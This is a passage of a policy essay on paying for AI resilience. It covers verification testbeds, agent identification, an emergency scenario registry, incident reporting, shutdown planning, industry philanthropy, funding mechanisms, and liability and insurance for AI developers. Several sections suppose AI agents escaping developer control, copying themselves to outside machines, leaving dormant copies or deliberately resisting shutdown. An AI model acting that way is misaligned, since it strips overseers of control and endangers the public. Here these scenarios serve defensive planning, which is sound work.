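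Prizes and shared hardware complement each other. A funder pays a prize only if someone solves the problem, which makes prizes useful when nobody knows which approach will work, but the teams carry the risk of failure. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning $3 million should spend at most $600,000, and a full rack of modern AI servers can cost more than $3 million. Without shared machines, only rich companies could compete for prizes that need such hardware.

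Fist and colleagues want small prizes for well-defined problems and a larger contest for complete systems. Each team in the contest would get a small cluster and a research budget, and the teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated. This is a better test than a demonstration by the inventor, because the parties to a real agreement would have strong reasons to cheat.

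A smaller project has already begun in Europe, where the verification company Lucid Computing is building a test site inside a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the institute will plan the attacks on the system without showing the company the plan in advance. Both sides will agree on publication rules before testing starts. This is the company's own account, and there are no results yet, but the arrangement addresses some of the problems that make paid audits hard to trust.

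### Identifying AI agents

Better means of identifying agents might have helped Hugging Face learn sooner who was responsible for the July break-in. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes systems outside the agents that would link their actions to a responsible party. An agent could carry an identifier that shows a website which agent is using it. Identity binding would connect the identifier to a person or company, and certification would let others check claims about the agent, such as what safeguards it has. If an agent started placing thousands of false orders, the website could block it, contact its operator and, where possible, undo the orders.

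Not every website needs to know the operator's name. A trusted intermediary could keep the name and reveal it only after an incident or a court order, which would protect people who use agents for private matters such as medical questions. But the intermediary would then hold a record that thieves and governments might want.

An agent that escapes its developer's control may present no identifier or a stolen one. A website could give unidentified agents fewer privileges to discourage them from hiding their identity. It would first need to tell agents from people, and a strict check could shut out people who value their anonymity.

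Some of the infrastructure for identifying AI agents could build on existing internet systems, which let browsers check that they have reached the right website. But no common scheme for identifying agents is in general use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues make traceable identity one of their ten principles for managing agents, but still list the infrastructure for it as a research priority.

### A registry of emergency plans

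Once people have traced an agent, they still need to stop it, which may take several organisations. Mengesha argues that these organisations should work out their responses in advance, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes scenarios. One might involve a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.
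2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies file plans for each scenario. They state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans, which all use the same format, and points out gaps, overlaps and possible improvements.
4. Drills and real incidents show where the plans fail, and the panel updates the scenarios.

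Comparing the plans in the registry is the most useful part, because it could reveal conflicts between them before an emergency. Suppose the developer plans to ask its cloud provider to switch off the affected machines, but the provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to wait for the developer's technical report, which takes two days. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the model running for two days.

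Mengesha draws on the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report possible health emergencies within a set time, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency's common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. Mengesha concedes that AI incidents are harder to categorize. For example, a cyberattack that disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems would concern two sets of authorities.

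Organisations that file good plans could get access to public computing power, government contracts or lighter regulation. Lighter regulation is a risky reward, because a developer could earn it with a well-written plan that it later fails to follow. Mengesha also proposes forfeitable bonds, which are a better incentive. Unannounced drills would also be a better incentive.

The scenarios could be public, but Mengesha would allow the authority to restrict access to the plans. Restricting access would keep attackers from studying the plans but also prevent the public from checking them. A sensible compromise would be to publish who has filed a plan and how each plan performed in drills.

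### Reporting incidents

The registry's scenarios will improve only if organisations report what goes wrong. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on what companies and victims choose to reveal. Fist and colleagues describe two bills in Congress that would require more disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the government, including those involving models used internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover internal models, such as one that showed without prompting that it could greatly speed up AI research.

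A reporting deadline for developers helps only once they know that something has gone wrong, and in July the victim reported first. Victims' reports are therefore needed too, and the Institute for Progress describes a proposed centre that would collect them. Banks, utilities and other essential services would tell the centre about AI-enabled attacks and weaknesses, and it would alert the others. If developers also reported to the centre, it could match an unexplained attack with a developer's missing agents.

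Victims may not report attacks if they fear embarrassment or lawsuits. The centre could make reporting safer by removing the victim's name from its alerts, since other banks can block an attack without knowing which bank was hit.

### Keeping essential services running

In an extreme emergency, the authorities might have to disconnect data centres or parts of the internet. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses depending on whether an AI system is deliberately resisting control. If AI systems get out of control by accident, for example by competing for computing power faster than people can react, automatic circuit breakers could stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. These should be quick to reset. If a system deliberately resists control, the authorities would start with closer monitoring and isolation, then move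 to network shutdowns and, in the worst case, power cuts.

Severe steps could do great harm themselves. Hospitals, food suppliers and pharmacies all depend on networks and power, and Gruetzemacher wants to prepare them so that a shutdown does less damage. This preparation could also make officials more willing to act. If p is the chance that the danger is real, H the harm a shutdown would prevent and C the harm it would cause, it makes sense to order one when

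p × H > C

Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 billion and would prevent $500 billion in harm if the danger is real. Officials should then wait until they are more than 10% sure that it is. If backup systems reduce the cost of a shutdown to $10 billion, officials should act once they are more than 2% sure. But if shutdowns cost less, a government could also be tempted to order them too readily or use them to silence its critics, so the law would need to specify who can order one and how long it can last.

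The calculation depends on estimating p, which may be the hardest part. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how incidents are detected and confirmed, though Gruetzemacher maintains that the response should still work if detection and confirmation go badly. That is plausible for an automatic breaker that resets within minutes, but much less plausible for cutting a region's power.

Backups may also have to last longer than in an ordinary failure. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies of itself that restart once the networks return, so the authorities would have to remove the threat before lifting restrictions. That could take weeks, during which a water utility would need people who can run its pumps by hand and enough fuel and chemicals to keep going, and pharmacies would need a way to dispense medicines without online records.

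Many hospitals and utilities already have backups, but backups designed for a single failure may not work in a wider shutdown. A hospital's spare computer is of little use if it needs the network that has been shut down, and two utilities may be counting on the same fuel supplier. A realistic drill would disconnect several services at once, under safe conditions, and record how long each could continue. Fuel stores, manual controls and staff training would also help in storms and power cuts, so they would be worth some of their cost even if nobody ever had to shut down a network because of AI.

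## Voluntary funding by companies, foundations and consortia

Fuel stores, emergency drills and pathogen sequencing all require funding years before anyone knows whether they will be needed. AI developers and charities linked to them have made some of the largest recent pledges of such funding. The largest came from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and owned about 26% of it in October 2025.

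### The OpenAI Foundation

That month, the foundation committed a combined $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases. It gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, then announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. Part of that money counts towards the $25 billion.

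The OpenAI Foundation granted $7.6 million in 2024, WTOP News reports, and about $41 million in 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation is therefore on schedule with its approvals, but much of the approved money is still unpaid.

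Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, wrote in 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is only about 13% of the $1 billion, and it also has to cover research on young people and on making models behave as intended. A single life-science programme is getting almost as much. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million for open scientific datasets, on the grounds that no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund some of the most valuable ones. That is a sound public-goods argument, but most of these datasets won't protect anyone from AI.

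Most recipients of the resilience money are hard to identify. In early October, the OpenAI Foundation still listed Zaremba's essay, which names no recipients, as its latest resilience news. SecureBio, the research organisation that helped to analyse the novices' laboratory transcripts, has since said that it received $17.2 million for its work on detecting pathogens. The grant is probably part of the $130 million, and will let SecureBio expand its monitoring and get results faster. SecureBio expects to show that a fast warning system is achievable, but says that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money. The grant would cover about a fifth of the annual cost of the sequencing programme that Grimm proposed for the CDC, which is $80 million.

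The foundation could afford more, at least on paper. Its stake in OpenAI, including rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets. If it were legally a private foundation, American law would generally require it to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, or more than $8 billion. To raise that much cash, it would have to sell or borrow against shares in an unlisted company. But at $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion, and some defences have to be ready within months of a new AI capability.

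### Discounts, grants and subscriptions

In September 2026, OpenAI, the company, announced a separate programme of subsidised security tools, training and support for essential services. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* puts the commitment at $1 billion, and The Straits Times reported that the programme would expand from the United States to partner countries within weeks.

A billion dollars of subsidised access can be worth less to recipients than a billion dollars in cash. Suppose OpenAI gives a water utility a tool with a list price of $100,000. The computing costs OpenAI $30,000, and the utility would have been willing to pay $20,000. The gift could be valued at any of these three amounts. Giving the utility $30,000 in cash instead would cost OpenAI the same and leave the utility $10,000 better off. The case for giving the tool is that the utility might spend cash on something that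 protects nobody else. A small utility probably has nobody to use the models, so the training and support may be worth more to it than the models themselves.

OpenAI also combines cash and credits in a smaller research programme. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that 14 policy projects will share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that one grant goes to NTI for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI. Yonsei's project, which uses AI to study how well South Korea's legislature oversees the government, is much less relevant to protective infrastructure.

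The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security in March 2026. The donors were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind share a parent company, so the donors belong to five corporate groups, which gave an average of $2.5 million each. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money and will use it to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the grants would pay for 50 engineers for one year. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

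IBM and Red Hat sell protection by subscription through Project Lightwell, so the project does not need donations. This makes the protection a club good, which largely prevents free riding but also excludes people whom the seller could protect at almost no extra cost.

Suppose that maintaining secure versions of some software costs $200,000 a year, however many firms use them. Ten firms would pay up to $100,000, $90,000, $80,000 and so on down to $10,000. A seller that charges everyone $50,000 gets six customers and $300,000, which covers the cost with $100,000 to spare. The other four firms go without protection that is worth $100,000 to them in total, and they are also the easiest for an attacker to break into. If the seller passes its fixes back to the open-source projects, those four firms benefit too, but customers then have less reason to subscribe.

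### Comparison with AI spending

Voluntary funding for protection against AI risks is tiny compared with the largest technology companies' capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results.

| Commitment | Amount | Form | Share of $725 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
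| Linux Foundation grants | $12.5 million | Cash | 0.002% |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience grants | More than $130 million | Cash | 0.02% |
| OpenAI Foundation, first-year plan for all programmes | At least $1 billion | Cash | 0.14% |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Mostly subsidised services | 0.14% |
| OpenAI Foundation, diseases and resilience | $25 billion | Cash, with no deadline | 3.4% if it paid everything in one year |

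OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, it uses up $130 million in about a day.

These comparisons show that the industry could afford to give more, but not how much protection it should buy. By Samuelson's condition, that depends on what the next dollar of protection would achieve, not on what data centres cost. Just 0.01% of the four companies' capital spending would pay for the entire CDC sequencing proposal.

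The two kinds of spending also differ because a data centre lasts for years and should earn back its cost, while donors don't get their money back. Some of the $725 billion has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. The table also leaves out what developers spend on testing their own models, which may reduce harm to others more than their donations do.

### Membership dues

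Consortia such as Akrites get companies to pay dues by offering selective incentives, in Olson's sense. Let d be the dues, b the value of the private benefits to the member, and k what those benefits cost the consortium to supply. The rest of the dues goes to the public good, and the member gets back r for every dollar spent on it. A company that looks only at its own interests will join if

b + r(d − k) ≥ d

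Suppose a consortium charges each member $1 million in dues, spends $300,000 of that on private benefits for the member and the rest on a public good, and the member gains 10 cents from each dollar spent on the public good. Its gain from the $700,000 is $70,000, so it will join only if the private benefits are worth at least $930,000 to it. A consortium therefore needs to offer private benefits that are worth far more to members than they cost to supply, such as sharing work that each member would otherwise do for itself.

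Tests for dangerous abilities are a good example, because every developer needs them and one good test can serve them all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in *Latest from the FMF* that its AI Safety Fund supported new tests of models' knowledge of dangerous viruses and bacteria. One of them was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 model did better than most experts.

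Consortium members will tend to fund what is useful to them. A consortium of AI developers has good reason to pay for a test that its members all need, but much less reason to pay for backup pumps at a water utility.

### Pledges that depend on a target

An assurance contract collects pledges only if their total reaches a target. The pledge for the incident-response centre in the earlier example works this way. The centre needs $2 million a year from each of ten companies and is worth $5 million to each.

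Such a contract can still fail if each of the ten companies expects another to refuse. A company that expects this gains nothing by pledging, because the contract will collapse anyway, so it is better off not pledging if doing so takes even a little of its lawyers' time.

The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a solution in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998): if the total falls short, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged. With a bonus of $100,000, one company's choices look like this:

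| What the other nine companies do | Gain if it does not pledge | Gain if it pledges, no bonus | Gain if it pledges, with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pledge | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| At least one refuses | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

With the bonus, each company does better by pledging, whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. All ten companies should therefore pledge, and the organiser should never have to pay the bonus. A foundation that set aside $900,000, enough to pay nine companies if the tenth did not pledge, could bring in $20 million a year and probably get its money back.

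The contract's weakness is that all ten companies must pledge. A company that values the centre at only $1 million will refuse, and one that values it highly can hold out for a lower price. The organiser could instead ask for eight pledges of $2.5 million, so that the centre could open even if two companies refused. Those two would get the centre for free, and each company would like to be one of them. But as long as fewer than eight have pledged, another company gains by joining, either because its pledge completes the total or because it earns the bonus.

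In experiments reported in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found that refund bonuses could raise the success rate of fundraising campaigns by 50% or more. Paying the bonuses only to people who pledged early worked about as well as paying them to everyone, and cost less.

The organiser announces the target, so companies don't face the uncertain threshold that caused Barrett and Dannenberg's groups to fail. But the organiser has to know roughly what the centre is worth to each company, which is hard to judge before the first emergency. The contract also covers only the period it names, so a centre that costs $20 million a year needs either a new round of pledges or a multi-year contract.

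### Quadratic funding

A donor or government that wants to support many small projects has a different problem, which is how to learn what each one is worth. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that it match private contributions according to a formula. If c₁ to cₙ are the contributions to a project, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

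The matching fund pays the difference between F and what the contributors gave. Many modest contributions therefore attract far more than one large one.

| Contributions | Total given | Project receives | Matching money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer gives $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Four developers give $1 million each | $4 million | $16 million | $12 million |
| Sixteen developers give $250,000 each | $4 million | $64 million | $60 million |

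The square roots are there to correct for free riding. When contributor i gives another dollar, F rises by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars. With four equal contributors, this comes to $4. A selfish contributor keeps giving until its own marginal benefit from the project, multiplied by this number, equals $1. That means

MBᵢ = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)

Adding this up over all contributors gives exactly 1, so their combined marginal benefit from another dollar of funding equals its cost. This is Samuelson's condition, and nobody had to reveal what the project was worth to them except through how much they gave.

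For the software library that twenty firms share, the formula produces the best total of $39 million. The firms would give only about $97,500 each, or $1.95 million altogether, and the matching fund would have to supply the other $37 million. Quadratic funding is therefore mainly a way to divide money that somebody else has already agreed to provide, and does little to raise it. If the twenty firms had to supply the matching fund themselves, each would again have to pay $1.95 million and would have the same reason to avoid paying.

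The open-source funding platform Gitcoin has used quadratic funding since 2019. Its matching funds are limited, so it scales the matches down to fit. As a result, the result above no longer holds exactly, because a larger match for one project leaves less for the others.

Collusion has been a persistent problem. A person who gives $1 million from one account attracts no match, but if they split the same amount equally among 100 accounts, the formula awards the project $100 million. People can also agree to support one another's projects, or a project can secretly refund its donors and keep the match. Gitcoin has responded with identity checks and with smaller matches for groups of accounts that tend to support the same projects. Both help, but they can reduce the match for real users who rely on the same software.

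Companies might be able to cheat without breaking a rule, by splitting a gift between two names. If the five corporate groups behind the Linux Foundation grants had each given $2.5 million under quadratic funding, the total would have been $62.5 million. If Google and Microsoft had each split the same gift equally between two of their names on the donor list, the total would have been about $85 million, with no extra money donated. A fund for AI protection would therefore have to count each corporate group as one donor.

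Quadratic funding also rewards projects that people have heard of. In an early 2020 round, a Twitter account promoting Ethereum was among the top earners in Gitcoin's media category. A small software library deep inside other programs may have millions of users who don't know it exists. Quadratic funding is therefore more promising for security tools that engineers choose themselves than for such libraries. It is also a poor fit for a national pathogen network, which is one large project with few informed donors.

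### Donors who create the risk

AI developers know a lot about the dangers of their products and can fund effective protection. But they may prefer to fund protection that doesn't interfere with their business.

The OpenAI Foundation has this problem in an extreme form because almost all its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. If it funded research showing that OpenAI should delay its next model, and the delay reduced the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, based on figures for the end of 2025. That is more than it planned to give away in its first year. Zaremba, who leads its resilience work, is also a co-founder of OpenAI. This doesn't show that the foundation has steered grants away from inconvenient research, but an outsider would need to see all its grants and rejected applications to rule it out.

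Unlike other donors, the foundation also controls the company. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specialises in non-profits, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity matters as much as whether its wealth goes to charitable causes. The foundation might prevent more harm by making OpenAI test its agents more safely than by paying for repairs afterwards.

SecureBio has to manage a conflict of interest of its own, because its AI team evaluates OpenAI's models. The grant can pay only for pathogen detection, and SecureBio says the grant places no limits on what any part of the organisation may research, publish or say. Those terms are a good safeguard, but they can't remove the worry about the next grant. Losing such a big donor would hurt SecureBio, since the $17.2 million is more than twice the total of two earlier grants to it, of $3.43 million and $4 million,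 listed by Open Philanthropy, another large funder.

Donors have less influence when their money is pooled. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AISI created for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the fund had more than £27 million in total and that OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects get money. AISI makes that decision, so a researcher who criticises OpenAI can still win a grant, though OpenAI can still stop giving.

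How independent funding needs to be depends on what it pays for. A sequencing machine detects a virus equally well whoever paid for it, so taking a developer's money for one does little harm. But research evaluating the developer's models needs a fund that the developer doesn't control.

Donations also do little to make a developer more careful. If a company gives $10 million a year regardless of how much harm its models do, better testing won't save it any of that money. Compulsory charges can rise with the risk, which gives the company a reason to reduce it.

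### Dependence on one supplier

Credits create a different kind of dependence, because recipients have to spend them on the donors' own products. In December 2026, OpenAI and AWS announced up to $25 million in credits for organisations that provide essential services. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* reports that each eligible AWS customer will get $50,000 to use OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Amazon's cloud. The full $25 million would cover 500 organisations. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, which are only one type of essential service. The credits expire on 31 March 2027.

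When the credits run out, a utility that has built its defences around these models will have to pay for them, switch to another tool or stop using them. Suppose a rival's tool costs $40,000 a year and switching to it would cost $30,000 in training and setup. OpenAI and AWS could then charge up to $70,000 for the first year without losing the customer, so the credits would have been a way of winning business as well as a gift.

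Relying on commercial models carries risks besides price. Hugging Face discovered in July that a commercial model can refuse to help in the middle of an attack. If thousands of utilities use the same model, they may all miss the same flaws.

The OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI's success, but it has made grants that don't tie recipients to OpenAI's products. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 non-profits, which may use any company's AI tools or none. Vouchers valid with any approved security supplier could give utilities similar freedom. OpenAI would have less reason to fund these vouchers, since some of the money would go to its competitors.

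### Measuring what companies contribute

A company's donations can make society more resilient even as its products make society more vulnerable. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to assess both effects in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. They adapted the framework that Gandhi and colleagues had tested on Australia and applied it to companies that deploy AI agents.

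Their version has 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, such as how widely a company deploys its agents and how much it lets them do without human approval. Four cover the ability to cope with failures, for example by stopping an agent quickly or repairing the harm it caused. The other eight cover longer-term measures, including public incident reports, outside testing and sharing defensive tools beyond the company's own products.

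They tried it on Microsoft, partly because it publishes unusually detailed documents, so gaps in them would be more informative. They searched 21 documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages, and kept 142. Microsoft's disclosures were strongest where resilience also helps sell products, as with agent identification and security tools. They were weaker on commitments that could cost it money or limit its freedom, such as emergency shutdowns, fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, and making amends to people harmed.

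The method depends heavily on careful reading, because a company could do well on a simple count of passages by writing at length about commitments it hasn't made. The indicator for risk thresholds had 25 relevant passages, more than any other, yet firm limits set in advance were among the weak areas. Many of the critical risks that Microsoft discusses lead to an internal notification rather than a ban.

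Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what Microsoft discloses. The company may do things it doesn't disclose, or may not do everything it says it does. They also can't generalise from one company. Nobody has yet checked whether two people using the method would reach the same results, or whether companies that do well on it cause less harm. They also warn that technology companies use the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation.

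The indicators don't measure money either, so they can't show whether $1 billion in subsidised access is generous. Judging that would require a record of cash paid, the cost of providing the services, and any conditions attached. American charities have to list their larger grants in annual tax filings, so the OpenAI Foundation's filing for 2026 should eventually show who received much of its resilience money. OpenAI has no such duty to report who received its discounted services or how much it spent providing them.

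## Making AI developers pay through levies, liability and insurance

Taxes, court awards and insurance premiums can rise with the harm a developer does, so unlike donations, they can change its behaviour as well as raise money. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the basic remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Whoever harms outsiders should pay a charge equal to the marginal external harm, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to outsiders.

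### How a corrective charge works

Suppose a developer is deciding how many tests to run on an agent with internet access. In this invented example, the first test is worth $10,000 to the developer, the second $9,000, and so on down to $1,000 for the tenth. Each test causes $4,500 of expected harm to outsiders because it carries a small chance of a large loss. Monitoring the agent would cost $1,500 per test and reduce the expected harm to $1,000 per test.

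| | Tests run | Monitoring | Expected harm to outsiders | Money raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No charge | 10 | No | $45,000 | $0 |
| Flat charge of $4,500 per test | 6 | No | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Charge equal to the expected harm | 8 | Yes | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The flat charge stops the four least valuable tests, which were worth $10,000 to the developer and would have cost outsiders $18,000. But it gives the developer no reason to monitor, because the charge is the same with or without monitoring. A charge that rises with the harm gets the developer to monitor, and the developer can then run two more tests than under the flat charge while doing less harm. The incentive is the same whether the money goes to victims, to a protective fund or to the treasury.

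### Putting a price on the harm

Some of AI's external costs are fairly easy to price. Electricity companies can meter data centres, for example, and in March 2026 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to pay the utility costs that their data centres cause, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). The risk that a model helps someone start a pandemic is harder to price because nobody can measure it that way.

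*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have not even thought of many possible catastrophes, let alone estimated their probabilities. For a loss of $5 trillion, the right charge would be $50 million a year if the annual probability were 0.001%, and $50 billion if it were 1%.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. According to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, an attack on the grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, and a $5 trillion loss would be 50 times larger than the $100 billion one. A pandemic could more easily cause a loss of that size, since one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion.

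AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government have insurers estimate the losses from imagined AI disasters, as its terrorism insurance programme does for events such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. These exercises would help estimate the size of a loss more than its probability. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises catastrophe estimates that look precise but rest on unexamined assumptions. That is a good reason not to trust any single figure, but charging developers nothing assumes the harm is zero, which the July break-in has already shown to be too low.

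### Harm larger than the company

Courts could in principle do the pricing afterwards, by making developers pay for the damage that actually occurs. In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell analysed why this fails when a party is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. If p is the chance of an accident, H the harm and A the company's assets, then

expected harm = p × H

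expected cost to the company = p × min(H, A)

Once H is greater than A, further harm costs the company nothing.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, who helped to write the White House's AI Action Plan. Ball imagined an attacker using one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion in damage, when the company was worth about $800 billion. If the chance of such an attack were 0.1% a year, the expected harm would be $5 billion a year, but Anthropic's own expected loss would be only $0.8 billion a year.

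Anthropic's private valuation has since risen to $965 billion, according to Fat Tail Daily's *Doomsday Prospectus* (2026), which also reports speculation that a stock-market listing could take it to $2 trillion. In its listing documents, the company warns investors that its systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so the warning matters less to them than to everyone else.

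| What the company can lose | Expected loss to the company per year | Share of the $5 billion expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $400 billion | $0.4 billion | 8% |
| $800 billion | $0.8 billion | 16% |
| $965 billion | $0.97 billion | 19% |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | 40% |

The $400 billion in the table is Baker's assumption about when an $800 billion company would go bankrupt, since much of its value is goodwill that would disappear in a crisis. Baker also estimates how much such a company would spend on safety, using a lower risk of 1 in 10,000. His results imply that each $20 million of spending cuts the risk to a tenth. The company would spend $13.3 million, whereas society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The missing $21.9 million would reduce expected harm from about $109 million to $8.7 million. (Baker gives $122 million for the first of these, which appears to include the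 $13.3 million already spent.)

In this model, a company that faces only 8% of the harm still spends 38% of the right amount, because the first dollars achieve the most. Its managers may also care about their reputations and their own lives. The shortfall in care is therefore probably smaller than the share of harm the company doesn't face, but it still leaves everyone else facing substantial harm.

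### Negligence and strict liability

American courts usually make a company pay only if it was negligent. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) explains that negligence is hard to prove with AI because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't legally count as one.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes extending it to advanced AI and cites OpenAI's break-ins as a perfect example. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful models when those models cause a catastrophe.

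Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. In the agent-testing example, if courts treat monitoring as reasonable care, the developer monitors and owes nothing for the remaining $1,000 of expected harm per test. It then runs nine tests instead of the eight it would run under strict liability. The ninth is worth $500 to the developer after the cost of monitoring, but its expected harm to outsiders is $1,000. Preventing it is therefore right, unless outsiders also gain more than $500 from the test, for example through a better security tool.

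Either rule requires identifying who is responsible for the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility might be divided among the model's developer, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. A European Union directive that applies from December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software sold commercially. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from much of their liability, but withdrew its support in May 2026, according to X-Risk Daily (2026).

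None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has, and none could be enforced after human extinction, because there would be no courts. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls harms too large for a company to cover "practically non-compensable" and gives the example of a million deaths. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, those deaths would amount to $10 trillion in damages.

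### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm linked to an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. The total would reflect the catastrophe that might have happened.

With Ball's figures and the 0.1% risk, $4.2 billion of the yearly expected harm is beyond the company's ability to pay. If related near misses had a 10% chance of happening each year, punitive damages of $42 billion for each one would restore the missing incentive:

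$42 billion × 10% = $4.2 billion

An $800 billion company could pay that. But if near misses had only a 0.4% chance each year, the damages would have to be $1.05 trillion, and the company would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that his approach would not work well if decision-makers expect warning shots to be rare.

Weil also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. A developer might, for example, block the trick that agents used to escape a test but leave their tendency to escape unchanged. He would therefore tie the damages to how much the precautions against the small harm also reduce the large risk. The rule would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would need enforceable reporting duties.

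Trout (2024) also argues, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that the award might be unconstitutional, that related near misses may be hard to identify, and that juries would make inconsistent guesses about the link. Companies might then see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety. The constitutional worry is serious because, if the near miss did $100 million in damage, a $42 billion award would be 420 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable. Weil himself thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

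### Compulsory insurance and shared liability

Weil also wants legislators to require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get a model insured wouldn't be allowed to train or deploy it. Shipping already works this way. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an oil tanker needs liability insurance to dock at nearly every major oil facility in the world.

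A fair premium for the $5 trillion risk would be $5 billion a year before the insurer's costs. Insurers would struggle to cover the payout, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total. EconoFact reports that insurers also lack reliable data on AI losses and fear extremely high costs. Compulsory cover of $50 billion would be more realistic. It would do little to change the incentives of an $800 billion company, which could pay that much anyway, but it would matter for a startup with $100 million in assets.

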